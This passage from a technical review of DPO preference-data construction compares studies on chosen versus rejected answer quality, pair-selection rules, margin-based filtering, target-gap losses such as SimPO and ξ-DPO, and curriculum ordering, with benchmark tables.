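$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

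To test this, they trained the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on high-scoring answers to UltraFeedback prompts. Further fine-tuning raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 12.7 to 35.8 percent, and online DPO raised it to 37.6 percent. On four other benchmarks, the two methods differed by less than a point. The results fit the theory well, but the theory applies only if the rejected answers are generated during training and left unfiltered. If developers generate these answers in advance or keep only the failures, their effects may not cancel.

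### Changing one side at a time

In their main experiments, Pan and colleagues gave each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts five answers and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained the same Tülu 3 model with ordinary DPO on pairs from different ranks, with $\beta$ at 0.1, and averaged three runs.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
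| None (starting model) | None | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Replacing low-ranked chosen answers with the best ones added 10.7 points to the win rate. Replacing high-ranked rejected answers with the worst ones added only 2.9, although it changed the average reward score more (by 5.3 points, compared with 4.0). Per point of change in reward score, replacing the chosen answers raised the win rate about five times as much as replacing the rejected ones.

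Both changes also widened the gap. Pan and colleagues therefore built further datasets that hold either the gap or the chosen answers constant.

| Change | Average chosen score | Average gap | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen answers, large gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3 → 33.0 |
| Better chosen answers, small gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3 → 28.4 |
| Wider gap, identical chosen answers | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6 → 33.0 |
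| Wider gap, identical chosen answers | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4 → 29.2 |

Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap almost equal added 8.7 and 7.1 points. Widening the gap with the same chosen answers added 1.4 and 0.8 points, which is within the sampling error. The rejected answers also had to improve to keep the gap almost equal, but the last two rows suggest that their quality hardly affected the win rate. The better chosen answers therefore probably account for most of the gain.

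This is strong evidence for chat, where a judge compares whole answers much as the reward model does. It's weaker evidence for other abilities. On GSM8K, better chosen answers added 1.1 points in the ranking experiment, and worse rejected answers added 1.4. On TruthfulQA, fine-tuning on the best answers alone scored 57.1, and DPO with the worst answers as rejected scored 62.2. This also suggests that the rejected answers matter, though the two methods used different learning rates.

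Pan and colleagues also cite *RS-DPO* (2024), which paired the best of several answers with either the worst or a random one, and they describe the results as similar. The AlpacaEval win rates were 72.5 percent with the worst answer and 70.0 percent with a random one, a difference within the sampling error. On MT-Bench, however, the random pairing scored 5.07, below both the worst-answer pairing (5.34) and the fine-tuned model (5.12). The evidence that any reasonable rejected answer works is therefore less consistent than Pan and colleagues suggest.

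### Rejected answers from smaller models

Cai and colleagues studied tasks where a program can check the answer. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming problems. They then ran DPO on another 24,248 problems, again with GPT-4o's solutions as the chosen answers. Every chosen solution had passed its tests and every rejected solution had failed at least one test, so the labels were reliable. For each model they trained, they varied only the source of the rejected solutions: the same model after fine-tuning, the same model before fine-tuning, or a smaller Qwen model.

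The table gives the average success rate over four attempts at each of 5,000 new problems.

| Student | After fine-tuning (%) | More fine-tuning on chosen answers (%) | DPO, fine-tuned student's failures (%) | DPO, original student's failures (%) | DPO, smaller models' failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6–62.6 |
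| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7–67.5 |

DPO with rejected answers from a smaller model beat DPO with the student's own failures in all 18 combinations of student and smaller model. The 7B and 14B students performed worse after DPO on their own failures than before it. The smaller models also needed 2 to 108 times less computation to write the rejected answers.

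Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the original 14B student's failures with those of a 1B Llama model, a quarter of the prompts at a time. The success rate rose from 59.73 percent to 61.58, 62.04, 62.67 and 63.28 percent. The first quarter produced more than half of the gain, so even a minority of answers from another model can help.

The fine-tuned 7B student's average success rate rose from 52.7 to 58.5 percent when the rejected answers were failures from a 0.5-billion-parameter model instead of the student's own. The share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts rose only from 69.9 to 70.5 percent, so it mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

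The advantage was also less uniform on other tests. On four external programming benchmarks, the 32B student averaged 53.9 percent after training on its original model's failures, slightly more than after training on failures from the two smallest Qwen models. In a separate mathematics experiment, the 14B student scored 81.3 percent on MATH-500 after training on its original model's failures and 82.0 to 83.2 percent after training on those of smaller Qwen models. For the 72B student, the differences were small and most favored its original model's failures.

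### Which part of a wrong answer helps

A smaller model's failures might help because of the specific mistakes in them, or only because DPO needs a rejected text to contrast with the chosen one. To test this, Cai and colleagues replaced the rejected programs with gibberish of the same length. They also tried real failed programs from other problems, adapting the function names and checking that the programs still failed. Finally, they shuffled the tokens of those programs, which destroyed any working code.

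| Student | More fine-tuning (%) | Gibberish (%) | Shuffled code (%) | Failure from another problem (%) | Failure from the same problem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

Gibberish as the rejected answer added about a point for the 7B student and almost nothing for the others, so arbitrary bad text is not enough. Failed answers to other problems gave roughly half or more of the remaining gain, so a student can benefit from a mistake without seeing it next to the problem it belongs to. DPO may discourage general features of a weak model's code, which would also fit the smaller gain from shuffled tokens.

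### Reference coupling and the `max(xs)` example

Cai and colleagues use "reference coupling" for how likely a rejected answer is under the reference model, here the fine-tuned student. They measure it as the average log-probability per token:

$$s=\frac{1}{|y_r|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$$

For the 14B student, $s$ averaged −0.09 for its own failures and −0.38 for the 0.5B model's failures, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 92 and 68 percent. Across the sources, higher coupling went with lower success rates at every student size. The correlations ranged from −0.75 to −0.97, but each covers only five to eight sources.

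Their explanation is that a student's own failures tend to be near misses, which have much in common with the correct answer and leave little to contrast. They illustrate this with a function that should return the largest number in a list:

- **Chosen answer:** `max(xs)`
- **Distant rejected answer:** `min(xs)`
- **Near miss:** `max(0, max(xs))`

The near miss returns the right answer unless every number in the list is negative. For the list −3 and −1, the three programs return −1, −3 and 0.

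Suppose one feature is +1 if the program selects the maximum and −1 if it selects the minimum, and a second is 1 if the program adds the mistaken lower limit of zero and 0 otherwise. The chosen answer is then (1, 0), the distant one (−1, 0) and the near miss (1, 1). DPO moves the model in the direction of the chosen features minus the rejected ones. For the distant answer, `min(xs)`, the difference is (2, 0), which favours selecting the maximum. For the near miss it is (0, −1), which only discourages the zero limit, because the feature both answers share cancels, as overlapping gradients do.

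Which wrong answer is better depends on the student. Suppose a student often selects the wrong end of the list, and the direction that would most improve it is (0.8, −0.6). The dot products with that direction are 1.6 for the distant answer and 0.6 for the near miss, so the distant answer is better. For a student that mainly needs to drop the zero limit, the direction might be (0.28, −0.96). The near miss is then better, with a dot product of 0.96 compared with 0.56 for the distant answer. Nobody can observe this direction directly in a real model, so Cai and colleagues tested coupling instead.

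They had each source write eight candidates per problem and chose the rejected answer by its likelihood under the fine-tuned 14B student. They kept only problems where the alternatives passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. With candidates from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, less likely rejected answers gave a success rate of 63.14 percent, compared with 61.88 percent for more likely ones. The other four sources showed smaller differences in the same direction, between 0.45 and 0.63 points. This is reasonable evidence that lower coupling helps a little when the source stays the same.

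Coupling doesn't explain the whole advantage of smaller models. In the same experiment, the least likely answers from the original 14B student had an average log-probability of −0.36 per token, while the most likely ones from the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged −0.24. The student's own answers were therefore less coupled, yet they gave a success rate of 59.9 percent, compared with 61.9 percent for the smaller model's answers. Reward calibration, which rebalances the two gradients, didn't remove the difference between sources either. Something else about another model's mistakes must help, but Cai and colleagues haven't identified it.

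### How far the results conflict

The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. In the UltraFeedback experiment, the win rate rose steadily as the rejected answers got worse, from 33.6 to 36.5 percent. Cai and colleagues also got better results when weaker models wrote the rejected answers. But they never varied the quality of the chosen answers, so their results can't show that the rejected answers matter more.

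The two setups differ mainly in how much the students could still learn from the chosen answers. The Tülu model gained 23 points in win rate from fine-tuning on the best answers alone. The Qwen students had already trained on tens of thousands of GPT-4o solutions, and fine-tuning on more of them changed their success rates by between −0.2 and 1.6 points. Because the Qwen students had so little left to gain from imitation, the rejected answers could decide the outcome. This explanation fits both sets of results, but no experiment has varied both the chosen and the rejected answers on the same task with the same student.

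"Quality" also has different meanings. A reward model can score an answer higher for being clearer, friendlier or more complete, so the rejected answer may still be correct. In the programming experiments, every rejected answer was wrong, and the kind of wrong answer varied by source.

A policy's own answers can help in one role even if they do harm in another. When Pan and colleagues replaced a tenth of their pairs with pairs that included the best of eight answers from the model itself, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 percent. That answer became the chosen one if it outscored the existing chosen answer, and the rejected one otherwise. The Qwen students' own answers, by contrast, were all failures and served only as rejected answers.

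Good chosen answers aren't necessary either. Training on pairs with low-ranked chosen answers still doubled the Tülu model's win rate, from 12.7 to 25.8 percent. Delta learning can work when both answers are weak, and Lee, Zhou and colleagues got small gains in mathematics from pairs in which both answers were wrong. In chat, models seem able to improve even when the chosen answers are poor, though they seem to improve more when those answers are better.

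Researchers also disagree about how good a rejected answer should be. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) warns that strong chosen answers aren't enough if the rejected ones are also too strong. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues for better rejected answers, because a wide quality gap can produce a large DPO margin, which brings the gradient weight close to zero. This argument applies only once the policy has learned to separate the answers, since all pairs start with equal weight.

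Some evidence favours rejected answers with more convincing mistakes. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a model to write coherent mathematical reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, and reports that these answers work better as DPO negatives than ordinary wrong samples. A reward model scored them almost as highly as correct solutions. This is compatible with the result on coupling, because a convincing answer from a specially trained model can still be unlikely under the reference model. In code completion, *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports exact-match scores of 32.7, 37.4 and 37.7 percent with easy, medium and hard false completions, so most of the gain came from replacing easy completions with medium ones.

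The student's existing knowledge may matter as much as how hard the mistake is to spot. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) used randomly selected wrong options from medical exam questions as the rejected answers. DPO scored 8 points below fine-tuning for Phi-3-mini and 14 points below it for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-3.2-3B, which started with the least knowledge of the subject, DPO scored 64 percent and fine-tuning 57. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but training against an obviously wrong option probably helps more when the model can't yet rule it out.

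## Which pairs should be selected for training, and in what order?

Five scored answers to one prompt can form 10 pairs, and 200 can form 19,900. Developers usually train on one pair per prompt, so they need a rule for choosing it. They can also leave out whole prompts, or train on some kinds of pairs before others.

### Five rules applied to one pool

Suppose a model writes 200 answers to "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" and a reward model scores them. The scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1. On average, the best of the 200 answers scores about 8.75 and the worst about 3.25.

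| Rule | Chosen score | Rejected score | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 8.75 | 3.25 | 5.5 |
| Best against a random answer | 8.75 | 6 on average | 2.75 on average |
| Two SDs above the mean against two below | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Two SDs above the mean against one above | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Smallest gap | about 6 | about 6 | almost 0 |

Pairing the best answer with the worst gives the largest reward gap, so a noisy reward model is least likely to mislabel the pair. But the policy would seldom write anything like the worst of 200 answers, which might break off mid-sentence or give dangerous advice. A random rejected answer is more typical of the policy, though about one in six would score above 7 and leave a gap of less than 2. The pair with the smallest gap usually consists of two middling answers, because most scores lie near the mean, and its label is little better than chance.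 Huang and Goyal's DCRM reselection would weigh each of these gaps against the distance between the answers.

Pairing the best answer with the worst also produces a wider score gap as the pool grows. The two extremes score about 7.2 and 4.8 on average with five answers, a gap of 2.3, and about 9 and 3 with 400 answers.

### What happens with hundreds of samples

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that when the best answer is paired with the worst, sampling more answers per prompt eventually stops improving the model and often makes it worse. They sampled answers to UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with ArmoRM and trained with DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 45.2 percent with 5 answers per prompt, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

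They then picked seven answers from each pool of 200: the best, the worst, and the ones closest to the mean and to one and two SDs on either side of it. Seven answers form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained four models on each. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and base versions of Llama and Mistral fine-tuned on ordinary dialogues. Pairing the answers two SDs above and below the mean gave the best result in most cases, with a win rate of 48.2 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

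The next table shows a repeat with 400 answers per prompt and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each cell is a length-controlled win rate in percent.

| Chosen answer | Rejected: worst | −2 SDs | −1 SD | Mean | +1 SD | +2 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 42.0 | 49.1 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 42.3 | 28.4 |
| +2 SDs | 39.4 | 50.7 | 48.4 | 46.8 | 35.2 | – |

Pairs with a small score gap did poorly, and so did pairs that included the very worst answer. Between those extremes, the choice mattered less. With the best answer as the chosen one, moving the rejected answer from two SDs below the mean up to the mean changed the win rate by less than a point, which is within the sampling error of almost 2 points. The results therefore support avoiding both extremes, but they don't show that two SDs below the mean is best.

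Xiao and colleagues did not test the best answer against a random one. Their closest test paired the best answer with the mean, and its result of 48.2 percent suggests that random rejected answers could work well in a large pool, unless they are almost as good as the best.

They attribute the failure of the worst answers to a very large reward gap saturating the DPO loss. The loss doesn't contain the reward model's scores, so the gap can't saturate it directly, but their training curves suggest an indirect route. Pairs of the best and worst answers produced the lowest training loss of the six datasets they tracked, so the policy learned to separate these pairs easily, but it improved less. Pairs that teach a shortcut also combine low training loss with less improvement.

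For practical use, they recommend taking the worst of five random answers as the rejected one and the best of the whole pool as the chosen one. The worst of five averages about 1.2 SDs below the mean, so it only roughly approximates an answer two SDs below, but the table suggests the difference hardly matters. With this rule, all four models improved steadily as the pool grew from 5 to 200 answers, except for a slight drop in Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200.

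The extra answers add little for the compute they take. With 400 answers per prompt, pairing the best answer with the one two standard deviations below the mean gave 49.1 percent. With only five, pairing the best with the worst gave 45.2 percent in the same study and 48.2 percent in an earlier paper.

### Two margins that measure different things

All these rules use the reward model's scores. The DPO margin instead measures the policy's progress on a pair, so it starts at 0 regardless of the reward gap. Later in training, it may be 4 on one pair and 0.1 on another with the same reward gap.

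*Less is More* (2025) compares reward gaps with DPO margins from small models trained on a sample of the data. The two were only weakly correlated, and some pairs with a large positive DPO margin had a strongly negative reward gap. However, DPO margins from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters agreed closely. The DPO margin is therefore more than noise, but it and the reward gap aren't interchangeable.

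Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two. In the derivation of DPO, the best policy's margin on a pair equals the reward gap. The difference between the reward gap and the current margin therefore shows how much the policy still has to learn from the pair. They call this difference alignment potential:

$$M_{\mathrm{AP}}=\big|r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big|-\big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big|$$

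Here $r$ is the reward model's score for an answer and $\hat r_\theta$ is the policy's own implicit score. In DPO, the implicit score would be $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is 0 for every answer before training. Huang and colleagues therefore use the policy's average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. The difference in this score between two answers shows which one the policy already gives a higher average log-probability per token. It is related to the DPO margin but not the same.

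The first three pairs in the table come from their data, with the reward scores rescaled to match the policy's. The last two are invented to show the remaining combinations. A positive lead means the chosen answer scores higher.

| Pair | Reward model's lead | Policy's lead | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Tabasco sauce the same as hot sauce? | +6.9 | +6.3 | 0.6 |
| An invitation to play a sentence game | +0.7 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
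| What are Zulu soldiers called? | +6.2 | −5.5 | 0.7 |
| Invented: wide reward gap, narrow policy gap | +6.0 | +0.5 | 5.5 |
| Invented: narrow reward gap, wide policy gap | +0.5 | +6.0 | −5.5 |

Selecting for large reward gaps would keep the Tabasco pair, while selecting for small policy gaps would drop it. The pair's alignment potential is low because the policy already prefers the right answer by about as much as it should.

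The Zulu pair shows why the formula uses absolute values. The prompt includes a film plot and asks for "No answer" if the plot doesn't contain the information. The plot doesn't contain it, but the reward model scored an answer that gave a name higher. Without absolute values, the pair would score 11.7, about seven times the average, and training would push the policy hard towards the mistake. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels more often on pairs selected with the absolute values than on those selected without them. But the absolute values also give a low score to pairs where the policy is confidently wrong and the reward model is right, even though these may be among the most useful.

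### The case for small DPO margins

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue for training on pairs with small DPO margins. They reason that DPO's gradient weight falls as the margin grows, so these pairs should produce larger updates.

They measured the margins with a Llama 3 model that had already been through DPO, using its earlier fine-tuned version as the reference model. They then trained a different model, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, on the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest margins. For comparison, they trained it on a random 10 percent and on 10 percent selected by SDPO, a method that favours pairs with large policy margins and labels to which the reward model assigns fairly high confidence. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in percent.

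| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest margins | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 17.84 | 16.58 | 17.92 | 16.58 |
| Skywork | 18.13 | 19.60 | 20.56 | 17.46 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.44 | 17.53 | 18.41 | 16.69 |
| RLHFlow | 18.74 | 18.57 | 19.85 | 18.09 |

Selecting pairs with small margins beat random selection on all four datasets, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points, about the sampling error of a single score. Training on a random tenth of the data worked nearly as well as training on the full set, and better on Skywork. Most of the gain in efficiency therefore comes from using fewer pairs, and the selection rule adds a little more.

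The gradient argument is also weaker than it looks because it applies to the margins of the policy being trained, which all start at 0. A margin from another model can at best predict which pairs will stay difficult.

Qi and colleagues also rank margins by their signed value, so a pair with a margin of −5 comes before one with a margin of 0. A margin of −5 means DPO training moved the other model towards the rejected answer. The label may be wrong, as with the Zulu pair, and such strong disagreement would lower the pair's alignment potential. The selected tenth can therefore contain pairs with disputed labels as well as pairs with margins near 0.

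A separate experiment trained reward models on the same subsets. With Skywork data, accuracy on reasoning questions was 83.5 percent with all pairs, 63.4 percent with a random tenth and 61.4 percent with the smallest-margin pairs. Cutting the data this much reduced accuracy far more on reasoning than on chat. Selecting the smallest margins also favoured longer answers, by about 7 percent on average. Length alone doesn't explain the method's overall advantage, because a subset of the longest pairs gave an overall accuracy of 73.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent for the smallest margins and 71.9 percent for random pairs.

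### Wide or narrow?

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different margins. *Finding the Sweet Spot* found that small reward gaps gave poor results, while Qi and colleagues selected pairs with small DPO margins, whatever their reward gaps. A pair with a large reward gap and a small DPO margin satisfies both recommendations. The label on such a pair is probably right, and the policy hasn't yet learned the preference.

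Huang and colleagues tested this combination by keeping the 40 percent of pairs with the highest alignment potential, about 24,000. They trained mainly with SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token. Training on the selected pairs gave a higher length-controlled win rate than training on a random 40 percent, by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9B. It also gave better results than training on pairs selected by either margin alone.

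A later experiment used newly generated data. Each model first trained on pairs for 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then on those pairs plus 10,000 more. The additional pairs were either unselected pairs from further UltraFeedback prompts or pairs from prompts the model had rewritten, with the pairs selected by reward gap or alignment potential. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent.

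| Additional pairs | Llama, DPO | Gemma, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 54.0 | 28.5 | 56.9 |
| UltraFeedback, no selection | 42.7 | 62.6 | 35.8 | 66.4 |
| Rewritten prompts, largest reward gap | 40.0 | 63.3 | 41.1 | 66.8 |
| Rewritten prompts, highest alignment potential | 42.8 | 63.9 | 43.8 | 66.9 |

Selecting pairs by alignment potential came first in every column, but with DPO it beat unselected UltraFeedback pairs by only 0.1 and 1.3 points. Its only large lead over them was with Llama and SimPO. The measure uses the same average log-probabilities as SimPO, so it may work better with SimPO than with DPO.

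A proof in the same paper offers some theoretical support. It shows that always training on the pair whose margin is furthest from its target takes fewer than half as many steps as training on random pairs. But the proof assumes that every answer has its own adjustable parameter and that the true rewards are known. In practice, a pair may be furthest from its target only because its score is wrong.

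### Thresholds and licences

A rule that takes one pair from every prompt will sometimes take two bad answers or two nearly equal ones. Developers can set minimum standards instead and drop the prompts that fail them. Suppose they sample four answers per prompt and keep the best and worst only if all of these conditions hold:

- The best answer scores above 6.
- The gap is at least 2.
- The longer answer is at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter one.

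The minimum score keeps the quality of the chosen answer high, the minimum gap makes a wrong label less likely, and the length limit restricts one incidental difference between the answers. In the wine-stain example, the best and worst of four answers score about 7 and 5 on average, so the gap condition alone would reject about half of such pools. Developers who worry about likelihood displacement can also filter out pairs whose answers have similar hidden states.

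Licences can also rule out pairs. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe two open Japanese models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The project builds its training data only with models under open-source licences, which excludes OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Claude and Llama. It also rejects permissively licensed datasets that an excluded model helped to make. This policy would rule out UltraFeedback, regardless of the quality of its pairs, because its ratings came from GPT-4.

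### Losses that set a target gap

A loss can also set how much each pair contributes during training. Plain DPO does this through its gradient weight, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls. The best $\beta$ seems to depend on the pairs. In results from an earlier method, β-DPO, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43 to 33 percent on pairs with small gaps and raised it from 7 to 31 percent on pairs with large gaps.

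SimPO adds a target. If $a_c$ and $a_r$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected answers, it replaces the DPO margin with

$$m_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=\beta\,(a_c-a_r)-\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the lead that the chosen answer should reach. Developers have to tune $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together, and the best values differ between datasets. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, replace both with a single target, $\xi$, for the ratio

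$$q=\frac{a_c-a_r}{|a_c+a_r|}$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi-q)^2\Big]$$

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones to nearly zero. Pairs below the target therefore keep training the policy, while pairs above it have almost no effect.

Suppose the target $\xi$ is 0.35. If the chosen answer averages −0.8 per token and the rejected one −1.2, $q$ is 0.4/2.0, or 0.2. The pair is 0.15 short of the target and has a loss of 0.0225. If the averages are −0.5 and −1.5, $q$ is 0.5, which is above the target, so the pair requires no change to the policy. $q$ reaches 0.35 when the rejected average is about twice as far below zero as the chosen one.

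Developers set $\xi$ by computing $q$ for every pair before training and choosing a value higher than nearly all of the results. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile for datasets labelled by a strong reward model, reasoning that such a model can rank answers of similar quality and so tends to produce small gaps. For weaker reward models, they use the 99.9th percentile. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in percent. AlphaDPO is a version of SimPO that adjusts the target for each pair.

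| Model and labels | Before training | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, weaker reward model | 24.0 | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 24.0 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 57.5 |
| Mistral 7B, weaker reward model | 19.0 | 20.3 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 33.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM | 48.7 | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 75.4 |

ξ-DPO beat plain DPO by 5 to 13 points, but it beat SimPO by only 2 to 3 and lost to AlphaDPO in one case. Its main benefit is that developers can calculate the target instead of searching for it. Lowering the percentile from 95 to 90 for Llama 3 with ArmoRM labels cost only 1.1 points.

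LeakyReLU is essential because it leaves wide pairs alone. Without it, the squared loss pulls any pair above the target back down, making the chosen answer less probable and the rejected one more probable. Removing LeakyReLU lowered Llama's win rate from 57.5 to 21.7 percent, below its level before training.

### Coarse comparisons before fine ones

Xu and colleagues trained on easy pairs before hard ones, but their results gave only weak evidence for any particular order. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) order pairs by what they compare, so that the model first learns which strategy suits a problem and then how to carry it out.

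Take the question "Which two consecutive whole numbers have a product of 156?" A pair for each stage could look like this:

- **Strategy pair:** The chosen answer notes that the square root of 156 is about 12.5 and checks 12 × 13. The rejected answer tries 1 × 2, 2 × 3 and so on, and gives up at 9 × 10.
- **Execution pair:** Both answers use the square root. The rejected one calculates 12 × 13 as 146 and concludes that no such numbers exist, and the chosen one corrects the multiplication.

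Mohsin and colleagues avoid mixing the two kinds of pairs because a good strategy with a slip can be ranked below a poor strategy without one, which makes the label a confusing training signal about strategy. They also leave out comparisons between two inferior strategies, which would train the model to rank approaches it shouldn't use.

They built the pairs from 450 mathematics problems as follows:

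1. The base model solves each problem eight times, each time with a prompt for a different strategy, such as working backwards.
2. A judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, scores every solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence.
3. For the first stage, the best solution becomes the chosen answer in seven pairs, one with each of the others. This gives 3,150 pairs with an average gap of 0.35.
4. The base model tries to repair solutions that scored below 0.4 without changing their strategy, in up to five rounds.
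5. The second stage uses 2,680 pairs of solutions with the same strategy, mostly a repaired solution preferred to its original.

The second stage covers finer-grained subjects, but the gaps within its pairs are not always small. About 45 percent of its pairs have a gap of at least 0.30, 30 percent fall between 0.15 and 0.30, and 25 percent are below 0.15. The paper says in one place that this stage prioritises small gaps and in another that it emphasises large ones. These shares match the second description.

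The judge's continuous scores help build the pairs, but plain DPO doesn't use them. The paper proves that the policy's margins will match the score differences if the labels follow Bradley-Terry probabilities. Under those probabilities, a score gap of 0.35 would make the higher-scoring solution the chosen one only 59 percent of the time. But in these pairs the higher-scoring solution is always chosen, so the proof doesn't apply to them unless the loss also takes the scores into account.

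Across seven base models, the share of problems on which the model picked the best strategy rose from 35–46 percent to 68–78 percent. Accuracy on the kinds of mathematics problems used in training rose much less, by up to 6.6 points. These figures cover the whole procedure, including the repairs and the judge's scores, so they don't isolate the effect of putting the coarse comparisons first.
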